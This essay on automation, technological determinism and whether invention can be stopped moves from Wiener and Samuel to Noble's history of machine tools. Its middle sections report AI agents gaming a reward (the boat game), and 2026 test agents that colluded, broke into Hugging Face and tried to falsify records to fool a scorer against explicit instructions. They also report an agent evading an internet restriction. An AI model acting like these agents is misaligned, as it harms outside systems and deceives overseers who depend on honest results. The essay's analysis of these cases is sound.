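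In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), Wiener argued that anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, must accept a slave's conditions of work. The cost of keeping a slave, or of fuelling and repairing a machine, limits the wage a free worker can ask for. If a machine does a job for 2 shillings a day, for example, a worker who has been earning 5 can keep the job only by accepting 2.

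The limit applies only to work the machine can do. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener predicted an abrupt end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour, but thought that varied ground, crops and weather would partly protect farm workers. His timing was wrong. He had told Reuther to expect a crisis within ten to twenty years, or two if there was a war, but in 1969, when the twenty years were up, American unemployment was about 3.5 per cent and Reuther's union was still growing.

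Wiener offered to support the union whether it wanted to suppress the new machines or help make them and secure the profits for labour. He thought refusing to help industry would not be enough, because someone else would soon have the same ideas. SNAC's *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952* lists a folder of his correspondence with Reuther on the subject. The union never went into the business of making the machines.

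This was a version of the class claim, and union ownership was a reasonable remedy because it would have changed who received the profits. But it would not have helped with a danger Wiener described at length eleven years later, that an automatic factory could defeat the union's purpose even if the union owned it.

### Why an off switch may not be enough

People often reassured themselves that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought this was wrong, and dangerous because it led people to assume that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His main counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts).

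A simple game-playing program scores each possible move and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose it gives 3 points for winning a piece, adds 1 point for each extra move open to it afterwards, and subtracts 1 for each move lost. A move that wins a piece but leaves it with two fewer moves scores 1. Another that wins nothing but gains two moves scores 2, so the program chooses that one. A learning program also reviews the games it has won and lost and changes the point values. If it raises the value of a piece to 5, the first move scores 3 and the program chooses it instead. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the point values but did not specify that choice.

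Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, the program could beat the man who had written it. He concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. That is true only in the sense that the programmer could no longer predict how the program would play. He could still stop the game whenever he liked.

The danger is greater when the machine is fast and its actions have consequences. Wiener argued that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before he can stop. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. In the same way, an operator with a working off switch may not know that it is time to use it.

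Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagined a clever Greek slave who ended up dominating a duller Roman master. The Greek had wishes of his own, though, and the checkers program had none, so the comparison works better as a point about delegation. A master who wants the benefit of a servant's judgement has to leave him some decisions instead of settling them all beforehand, and this is true even if the servant is a machine that wants nothing. Aristotle had imagined self-working tools that would obey or anticipate their master's will, but a tool that only obeys may fail to anticipate what he would have wanted.

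### Two hundred pounds from a monkey's paw

Wiener illustrated this failure with "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a story by W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major brings home from India a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three people. His friend wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official arrives from the factory where the friend's son works. The machinery has killed the son, and the company denies any responsibility but offers £200 as a consolation. The father then wishes his son back. Something knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

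The father's first wish came true exactly as he had worded it. He wanted £200 with everything else left as it was, but he asked only for the money. Many events could have fulfilled this wish, including a legacy, a lottery prize and a death at the factory, though he would have ranked them very differently. Adding "and my son must not die" would have excluded one bad outcome but left others, such as his wife's death. His second wish had the same fault, because he asked for his son back without saying in what condition.

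Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" illustrates literal-minded magic less well than Wiener thought, because the paw is meant to hurt the people who use it. A holy man put a spell on it to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. Magic that was merely literal would have had no reason to grant the wish for money through the son's death rather than through a legacy.

In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes so many bottles that the unsold stock bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose a bottle costs 3 cents to make and sells for 4, and customers want 10,000 a day. A factory that makes 10,000 earns a profit of $100 a day. At its maximum of 15,000, it spends $450, takes in $400 and loses $50. In this case the harmful outcome is the one that best satisfies the owner's instruction,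 so the machine produces it without anyone intending harm.

A warehouse takes months to fill, and an owner who visited it would notice the bottles, so Wiener's fears about speed apply better to his military example. He expected armies to use war games to train learning machines for nuclear war, since nobody could gather enough experience from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival, before anyone had time to notice the mistake. He therefore advised that anyone who could not interrupt a machine once it had started should be quite sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

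### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the engineer who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". He said that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, produces nothing that people have not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel accepted that a program might one day revise its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only if somebody had first told it how. He thought that machines could carry out human wishes in ever more elaborate ways but could never have a will of their own.

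This is a fair answer to Wiener's language about escape and to his clever Greek slave. It doesn't answer the bottle factory example, in which a machine with no will ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do. If machines only follow instructions, a mistake in the instructions matters more, because the machine will not correct it. Trouble can also start with Samuel's subsidiary intentions, because a programmer may approve of an aim without having thought of everything the machine might do to achieve it.

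In 2016 researchers at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

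Samuel could correctly say that the circling followed from the scoring rule and the method of learning, both of which the researchers had put in. But the principle that "nothing comes out that people have not put in" would not have helped them predict the circling, because it only describes where a machine's behaviour comes from. The researchers had not foreseen the circling boat, just as the father in Jacobs's story had not foreseen the official at the door.

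### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The boat harmed nobody, but in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results without waiting for a person. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and was told that any other route would count as a failure. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way, though nobody had intended this.

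Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

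Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, and some agents did hope to find them. But within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden data for any task. They had also read a paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. They therefore looked for ways to make a forbidden solution seem legitimate, and hoped that material held by Hugging Face would help. OpenAI was not running the check, so an agent that simply handed in the data would have passed.

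As in the bottle factory, a measure of success replaced the purpose. OpenAI wanted to learn what its agents could do under certain rules, and it would have learned nothing from a pass obtained by deceiving the scorer. Wiener's point about speed also applies. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of those using it had joined the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

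But unlike the monkey's paw, which took the father's wish literally, the agents disregarded the words of their instruction and pursued the pass mark. The father had never said that his son must live, whereas OpenAI had told the agents which route to take. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and one agent declined to take part because the attack was malicious. A more carefully worded instruction might not have stopped them, which makes the case more troubling than Wiener's examples. Training may have rewarded passing more reliably than keeping to the rules, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

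Not every agent pursued its own score. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others, and agents recruited those with little of their budget left for such experiments. Pursuing only one's own pass mark does not explain this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help peers, and report a researcher's suggestion that training in collaboration might explain it.

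The agents made no demands and were not trying to overthrow anyone, though their collective sacrifice and their message board with its own organisers may recall Čapek's robots. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried to falsify records to mislead the scorer. The worst deception he found was about as serious as making a harmful change to software and describing it misleadingly.

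The incident supports the claim about individual machines, since some acted against their maker's purpose and explicit instructions. It does not show that all such systems would behave this way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not intended for release. However, about 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. The incident also does not show that people had lost the power to intervene, since Hugging Face cut off access and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype. But the prototype's agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, a period that the investigators were not asked to examine.

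Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to this narrow scope and to OpenAI's right to remove material from the report. Some also blamed the test, because an agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the incident was "a major warning shot".

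The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of what agents had done, most far too long for a person to read in that time. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

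## Whether invention follows a course that nobody can stop

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The previous October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had argued in *The future of AI is already written* that bans and other barriers could delay a technology like AI but never prevent it. They compared humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

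The argument that nobody can stop the course of invention combines two claims. The first is that inventions come in a fixed order because each depends on earlier ones. The second is that nobody can decline an invention that is useful enough. Either could be true without the other. Even if only one sequence of inventions led from the water wheel to the nuclear reactor, people might still stop partway through it. Rivalry might also push everyone to follow whichever sequence somebody had started first, even if many were possible.

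### Inventions that several people made at once

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. The two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) repeats some of their examples on his blog, The Technium. Four men in four countries found sunspots in 1611, about three years after the telescope was invented. Six men claimed to have been the first to run a railway by electricity. Kelly quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking whether the electric railway was not inevitable once there were railways and electric motors.

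Such cases are good evidence that inventions don't depend on a particular genius. If Galileo had never looked at the sun, the other three would still have found its spots. But the four observers were all Europeans with the same new instrument and much the same education, so their discovery shows only what people in that position were likely to find next. The list also leaves out everything that only one person invented, so it can't show how common simultaneous invention is. And a loose description can make several discoveries look like one. The historian Thomas Kuhn pointed out in 1959 that the men who supposedly discovered the conservation of energy simultaneously had not all said the same thing.

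The sociologist Robert Merton stated the idea more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. The second condition depends partly on governments and firms, which choose what research to fund.

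Societies that had no contact make a better test. Barnett and colleagues point out that when the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, both peoples had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, though they had been separated for more than ten thousand years. They conclude that problems often have only one efficient solution, and they count the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made separately. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Historians often blame the lack of draught animals, but he notes that a wheelbarrow doesn't need any.

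The Incas governed millions of people without writing and kept their accounts on knotted cords. Someone who knew only the history of Mesopotamia might have concluded that an empire with a bureaucracy needed writing first. People in the Old World and the New World developed many of the same things, but not all of them, and not always in the same order.

### Heilbroner's single road

The American economist Robert Heilbroner gave the best-known argument for a fixed sequence in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He believed that a society had to pass through the age of the hand-mill before reaching the steam-mill, the age of steam before hydroelectric power, and the age of electricity before nuclear power. His evidence included simultaneous invention and the absence of technological leaps. Nobody in 1700, for example, was trying to get power from the atom. He also thought many scientists could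 predict in general terms what technology would be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years.

He gave two reasons to expect such a sequence. People can't build a machine until they have the necessary knowledge and workshops capable of making it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in ancient times, but a useful steam engine needs a large iron cylinder with a piston that fits it, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton still found hard to make in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also supply the parts, which requires specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

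These reasons show that some inventions can't come before others, but not which one must come next. Suppose invention A makes B and C possible, and D requires B. People could invent them in the order A, B, C, D; A, B, D, C; or A, C, B, D, and they could stop at any point. In Drago's example, nobody can attack or defend a computer network before networks exist, but better methods of attack don't have to come before better methods of defence.

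Countries that adopt an invention from elsewhere can also skip steps. Millions of Africans bought mobile phones without having had a landline. Heilbroner's sequence is therefore more plausible for the first society to develop a technology than for those that adopt it later.

Heilbroner set out the limits of his own case and did not claim to have proved it. He noted that some societies take little interest in productive technology. France and England both tried making goods from interchangeable parts before the United States did, but the method took hold only in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He thought technology seemed to drive history mainly during "high capitalism and low socialism". On this view, technology looked unstoppable in that period because technical change was rapid and the institutions that could guide or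 stop it were still rudimentary.

*Are technologies inevitable*, an essay on the economics of innovation, takes a similar position. It argues that inventors have explored the possible combinations haphazardly, and that a technology with an early lead tends to keep it. People can therefore do a great deal to change the timing, order and details of technologies, although the major ones will probably appear eventually, possibly after a long delay. Wheelbarrows, for example, became common in medieval Europe about a thousand years after the Chinese had them.

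### What Marx's hand-mill sentence commits him to

Heilbroner read Marx's sentence about the hand-mill and the steam-mill as a statement of technological determinism. He thought it needed correcting, because the Soviet Union had the technology of capitalism without the capitalists. He wrote that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager.

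Scholars still disagree about whether Marx was a determinist. Those who think he was rely less on that sentence than on his 1859 preface. There he wrote that people enter into relations of production, such as those between mill owner and weaver, that suit the stage their productive forces have reached. When the forces outgrow the relations, he argued, a period of revolution begins.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this as a serious theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Left Voice, a socialist website that considers his reading fatalist, reduces it to the theses that productive forces tend to develop throughout history and that their level of development explains a society's relations of production. One objection is that relations of production also influence productive forces, since mill owners did much to develop machinery. Cohen answered with a functional explanation, the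 kind a biologist gives by saying that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. On this account, a society has mill owners because, at that stage, having them helps its productive forces grow. The owners' influence on machinery is therefore part of the explanation.

To explain the relations of production by the productive forces, Cohen had to be able to describe the forces without mentioning the relations. *A critique of the technological interpretation of historical materialism* (1992) argues that his way of separating the material side of production from the social side is defective. The self-acting mule shows why the separation is difficult. An engineer can describe its gears without mentioning employers, but explaining why Roberts built it requires mentioning the spinners' strike.

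MacKenzie objects that Marx's productive forces include workers' skill and knowledge as well as machines. If so, people acting deliberately are among the forces that make history. Following the critic Raymond Williams, he adds that "determine" can mean limiting what people do as well as compelling it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in 1990 that a theory should count as technological determinism only if, under it, technology itself fixes the course of society by laws that hold whatever people want. He concluded that Marx's theory doesn't qualify, because its driving force comes from people and their economic relations.

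Cohen has the better reading of the 1859 preface, and MacKenzie has the better reading of the chapter on machinery in *Capital*, but neither reading implies that Marx thought nobody could stop invention. Even in Cohen's version, productive forces grow because people facing scarcity are clever enough to find improvements and sensible enough to keep them. They have good reasons to accept a better loom, but they could still refuse it.

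### How rivalry can leave only one outcome

Reasons of that kind can still come close to compulsion. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies make real choices about technology, but those that refuse a powerful one become poorer or weaker than their rivals. They then lose wars and markets, or change their minds and copy the winners. After a few centuries most surviving societies have the technology, and it looks as if they never had a choice.

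Individual choices can produce a predictable result. Suppose ten countries decide independently whether to build a new weapon, and each has a 90 per cent chance of deciding against it. The chance that all ten refuse is only about 35 per cent. If one country builds it, the other nine have to decide again, knowing that another country has the weapon.

Historians who study one invention closely find quarrels, accidents and alternatives, while scholars who compare whole societies over long periods find the same technologies almost everywhere. Dafoe reconciled these findings by arguing that competition may later remove most of the alternatives.

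The mechanism works only under certain conditions:

1. The technology gives those who have it a large advantage over those who don't.
2. Rivals are near enough, and hostile or competitive enough, to use that advantage.
3. They can use it soon, before a society that refused has time to find another answer.
4. No authority or enforceable agreement binds all of them.

The third condition separates weapons from most other inventions. If two equally rich countries are both growing at 2 per cent a year and a new technology raises one's growth to 3 per cent, that country will take about seventy years to become twice as rich as the other. A country with a decisive weapon can defeat the other in one war. The fourth condition did not hold for the English mill owners, because the Factory Acts bound all of them.

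Rivalry also favours technologies that increase power, whether or not they serve what people want. It can spread a weapon even if everyone would be better off without it.

### Mechanize and its critics

Barnett and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI. They accept that people have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They think AI that replaces workers has no substitute either. Someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room she is in, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They argue that any nation that declined such machines would quickly fall behind.

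Nuclear weapons are their strongest example, but the example supports only part of their claim, because no country prevented the weapon from being invented. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers in the 1970s, but today there are nine. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden gave up its programme before building any. Many states declined the most powerful weapon ever made and survived, although many of them had the protection of an ally with nuclear weapons, so rivalry hadn't disappeared.

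Drago, who co-founded a start-up called Workshop Labs, objects that nobody could ever refute Mechanize's position, because whenever people do without a technology, the position's defenders can say that the technology wasn't decisive. This is partly unfair. Barnett and colleagues named AI as decisive in advance, and if most work still hadn't been automated in a century, that would count against them. The objection is stronger against their argument about human cloning. They say cloning might need decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a hundred years of restraint wouldn't count against them.

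He also notes that the essay ends by advertising for engineers, and argues that a company shouldn't need to recruit people to reach a goal it believes is inevitable. This proves little, because a firm can expect a market to appear whatever it does and still want to enter it first.

Drago's alternative is to develop AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete on price, and he thinks they could support this kind of AI in the same way. He expects workers to pay for tools that keep them employable. But a hotel owner who wants clean rooms will prefer robots to cleaners if the robots cost less. Drago also fears that the market for helpful AI will shrink as people lose their wages, so his proposal depends on acting early.

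In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects to what Mechanize assumes about the future. Humanity is not very good at acting together now, but it may improve, and a civilisation that could form intentions could choose among technologies. Kulveit is also the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and evidently regards the loss of control it describes as a danger that can and should be prevented.

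Barnett and colleagues also think full automation is desirable, because it could bring great wealth and medical cures. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose writer also calls himself a technodeterminist, raises the same worry as *Gradual Disempowerment* about citizens whose work the government doesn't need. Even if a technology is certain to arrive, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry it along. Mechanize concedes that people can delay it, and a twenty-year delay would last about half a working life.

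### Techniques that people have declined

Biologists stopped some of their own experiments in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off some recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared making bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, so the full pause lasted about seven months. In 1976 the American government issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years, when the feared harm had not appeared.

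The pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those depended on public money. They also lost little by pausing, since everybody expected to resume. Asilomar is therefore evidence that scientists can stop for long enough to agree on rules, but not that they could have abandoned the technique.

Japan limited guns for much longer. Its armies used them in great numbers in the late sixteenth century, but after the Tokugawa family had united the country, the government restricted gun-making and the weapon lost most of its military importance. Farmers kept guns to protect their crops, so the ban was never complete. The restrictions lasted some two hundred and fifty years, during which Japan fought no major foreign war. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. This roughly fits Dafoe's mechanism, because the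 restraint survived while Japan had no rival within reach and collapsed when one appeared.

Biological weapons are harder for him to explain. The United States renounced them in 1969, and most countries later joined a convention that bans them. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly enlarged its own programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. Even so, the United States has not restarted its programme in more than half a century. It already had nuclear weapons, and germs are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that uses them, so biological weapons offered too little advantage to force any country to build them.

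Human reproductive cloning has been technically conceivable since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Many countries forbid it, and a country that allowed it would gain almost nothing over its neighbours for at least twenty years, until the cloned children grew up.

People have therefore refused to use techniques for months, decades and centuries, mostly where they lost little by waiting or their rivals were far away. None of these techniques offered as much as Mechanize expects from AI, so these cases don't show what would happen if refusing meant losing a war or an industry.

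### The pauses of 2026

AI companies had begun to confront that problem before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made Dafoe's mechanism part of its policy. It had once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

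Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some work that summer. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had suspended training to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's "Path to Astra", the company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

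On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. But according to the news agency ANI, the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own was the evaluators, which Altman promised to match. A company can admit evaluators without slowing development. Ten days after the piece was published, Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

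OpenAI then stopped more of its work after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It would resume training only when it was confident of further safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in tests. On 30 September Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon.

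Only a government could hold all the American companies to the same pause. President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The United States and China had meanwhile agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks by November, but not to any limit that either could enforce.

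These pauses prove that a leading company can stop part of its training, restart it and remain in business. They are also evidence against the view that such systems have already grown too important to interrupt, since OpenAI interrupted them. They are much weaker evidence on whether a company could stay stopped. Suppose two firms start level and their systems' abilities double every four months. If one firm stops completely, its rival's systems will be about 8 per cent more capable after two weeks and eight times as capable after a year.

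It is also unclear whether the pauses were a sacrifice. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has reasons to stop them apart from the public good, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. To learn whether a firm can decline a profitable technology, one would have to see it hold back a system that worked as intended, and keep doing so while rivals took its business.

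## Whether the fear hides the people who decide

People at OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause some of their training in 2026, and people there decide when to resume it. Describing AI as simply advancing leaves them out. Critics of the idea of autonomous technology have long complained that it hides the people who make the decisions about every technology, and so protects them.

### Albert Speer's excuse

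Speer ran Hitler's armaments ministry from 1942 and was later tried at Nuremberg. In his closing statement he said that Hitler's dictatorship was the first to make full use of modern technology. Radio, he said, had brought eighty million people under the will of one man. Earlier dictators had needed subordinates who could think for themselves, but telephones and teleprinters had let orders go straight to the lowest ranks, who obeyed without question. He also warned, in a passage Winner quotes, that in another great war nothing would stop "unleashed technology and science" from completing the destruction of mankind.

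Winner rejected this as an excuse, but he found it remarkable that European and American audiences had accepted it so willingly.

The tribunal found that Speer had told Fritz Sauckel, who recruited labour for the Reich, how many workers he needed, knowing that Sauckel would supply foreigners taken by force. Even if such a request went by telephone, a person had to make it. The judges sentenced Speer to twenty years, counting in his favour that he had obstructed Hitler's order to destroy German industry in the last months of the war. Hitler still had telephones and teleprinters then, so Speer's obstruction is evidence against his excuse.

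By Speer's account, radio and the telephone gave one man more control than any earlier dictator had. Even if that account were true in every detail, the technology it describes would still have been under human control.

In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer who studied the American arms industry, called it self-defeating to see man as the captive of his weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. He thought that people who believed in a Frankenstein weapons system would feel unable to do anything about it, and he wanted the public to identify the officials who ordered the weapons.

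However, a belief can discourage people and still be true. Like Marx's 1844 argument that the alien power over the worker must be another man, Melman's remark also doesn't account for cases where people make every decision but no one controls the outcome. If two governments arm because each fears the other, identifiable officials sign every order, but none of them commands both sides. Winner, who quotes Melman, conceded that his own approach was one-sided and that ideas of autonomous technology had sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies. He kept the approach because he thought the usual ways of talking about politics ignored important questions about technology.

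### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The American historian David Noble, whom Melman encouraged, tried to identify the people behind a single technology. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) examines the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, gives a fuller history.

A machinist traditionally guided the cutting tool with cranks and levers, and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. Factories made many parts in small batches, so an automatic machine needed new instructions for each kind of part. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to provide them.

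Engineers at General Electric demonstrated record-playback in 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The machine then repeated those movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Each new part required a new recording, so the factory still needed the machinist.

In numerical control, a programmer worked from the blueprint instead. For a slanting cut 4 inches across and 3 inches up, the tool had to travel 5 inches. At 10 inches a minute this took half a minute, so the programmer set one motor to 8 inches a minute and the other to 6. A curved part might need thousands of such instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a working milling machine three years later.

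The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. It paid for more than a hundred numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. It also promoted a programming language, APT, that required large computers and highly trained programmers, which most small firms could not afford. General Electric dropped record-playback after selling one system, which the buyer soon converted to numerical control.

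Kurt Vonnegut was a publicist at General Electric at the time, and its record-playback lathe inspired *Player Piano* (1952), his novel about a society in which machines have taken over the work. Noble points out that Vonnegut blurred the difference between the two methods. His readers could come to fear automation without knowing that engineers had developed a kind that kept the machinist.

### What the managers wanted

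Noble argued that numerical control won partly because managers wanted to take control of production from machinists. General Electric had lost a bitter strike in 1946, shortly before the record-playback project began, and its engineers did not tell the union about their work. One visitor to a demonstration said he wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". Earl Troup, who worked on applications at General Electric, told Noble that machinists still determined speeds and output under record-playback, whereas managers did under numerical control, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?"

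Noble heard much of this about thirty years later, when people may have remembered their reasons as tidier than they were. His evidence from factories already using the machines is stronger. Supervisors at the Torrin Company in Connecticut told interviewers that operators couldn't write programs because they didn't know how to set cutting speeds. When the interviewers pointed out that the same men set speeds on ordinary machines, the supervisors said that operators couldn't understand the programming language. But operators in the shop were already reading the tapes to catch programmers' mistakes. Finally the supervisors admitted that they didn't want people on the shop floor making programs. This shows why managers kept programming in the office once they had numerical control, but not why the Air Force paid for the technology.

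There is also a technical explanation, and Noble conceded part of it. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts that required movement along four or five axes at once. No machinist could make such a part by hand, so there would have been nothing to record. Visitors to General Electric also complained that the system copied any error in the original and added its own, and that its roughly 200 electronic tubes were too complicated for a workshop. Lowell Holmes, who led the project, said he had ideas for answering some of the criticisms but no money left to try them.

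Reviewers disagreed about how much the managers' motives explained. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, records that the labour historian David Brody accused Noble of dogmatism and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the book but thought it neglected economic explanations. B. Kuttner, the president of a computer tool and die company, wrote to the New York Review of Books in 1984 that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, too many for hand work and too few to justify building a special machine. He claimed that such workshops had about 90 per cent of the machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that a 1983 survey found 60 per cent of them in plants with more than a hundred employees.

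The technical explanation is convincing for complicated aircraft parts. But machinists could already do most metalworking jobs easily, and record-playback never had a proper trial on those. The workshops Kuttner described chose between numerical control and hand work because nobody offered them record-playback. Numerical control might have overtaken record-playback anyway as computers became cheaper, since a computer can calculate a new tool path without somebody having to make the part again, as a recording requires.

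Recording a worker's movements survived as a method where the skill was hard to express in numbers. In the 1960s Trallfa, a Norwegian wheelbarrow maker, developed a paint-spraying robot that repeated movements a painter had shown it. Engineers therefore had no fixed objection to copying a worker. Noble's claim is safest when read as describing one reason among several. He said he stressed the managers' motives because other writers usually left them out.

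### What happened to the machinists

Some machinists lost much of what they had valued in their work. One at Boeing, who was used to planning whole jobs himself, said of his new machine that "my brain wasn't needed any more". Managers had fitted the machine with a switch so he could signal the office when he wanted permission to go to the toilet. At Hamilton Standard in Connecticut, the number of people working directly on production fell by half between 1969 and 1979, while output rose every year.

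But managers did not get the control over the work that they had expected. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so somebody who understood metal had to watch the cut. Many firms put unskilled people on the machines and then changed their minds because collisions were so expensive. The machines had a dial for adjusting the programmed speed, which operators often set to 70 per cent. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent of the intended speed, so that they would still run at 91 per cent after operators turned the dial down. Others locked the dials and found they couldn't get good parts without them.

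In 1965 the union at General Electric's works in Lynn, Massachusetts, struck for four weeks over pay on automatic lathes and won the same rate as for ordinary ones. The automated section still had the plant's highest scrap rate and highest staff turnover. In 1968 managers planned an experiment in which operators would work without a foreman, take on more of the planning and receive a 10 per cent bonus. Morale improved and scrap fell, but the company ended the experiment after a few years. It said extending the scheme would cost too much. The union's business agent said the company was losing control over its workers.

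If the agent was right, managers gave up better production to keep their authority, which is strong evidence for Noble's view of their motives. Their experience also shows the limits of looking for the people who decide, because they did not control the results of their decision. Like the mill owners who bought self-acting mules, these managers chose a machine to reduce their dependence on skilled men and remained dependent on them.

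### The bicycle and the people left out

In 1984, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out a general method for studying such choices, which they called the social construction of technology. They refused to explain a machine's success by saying it worked best, because people often disagree about what "working" means until one design has won.

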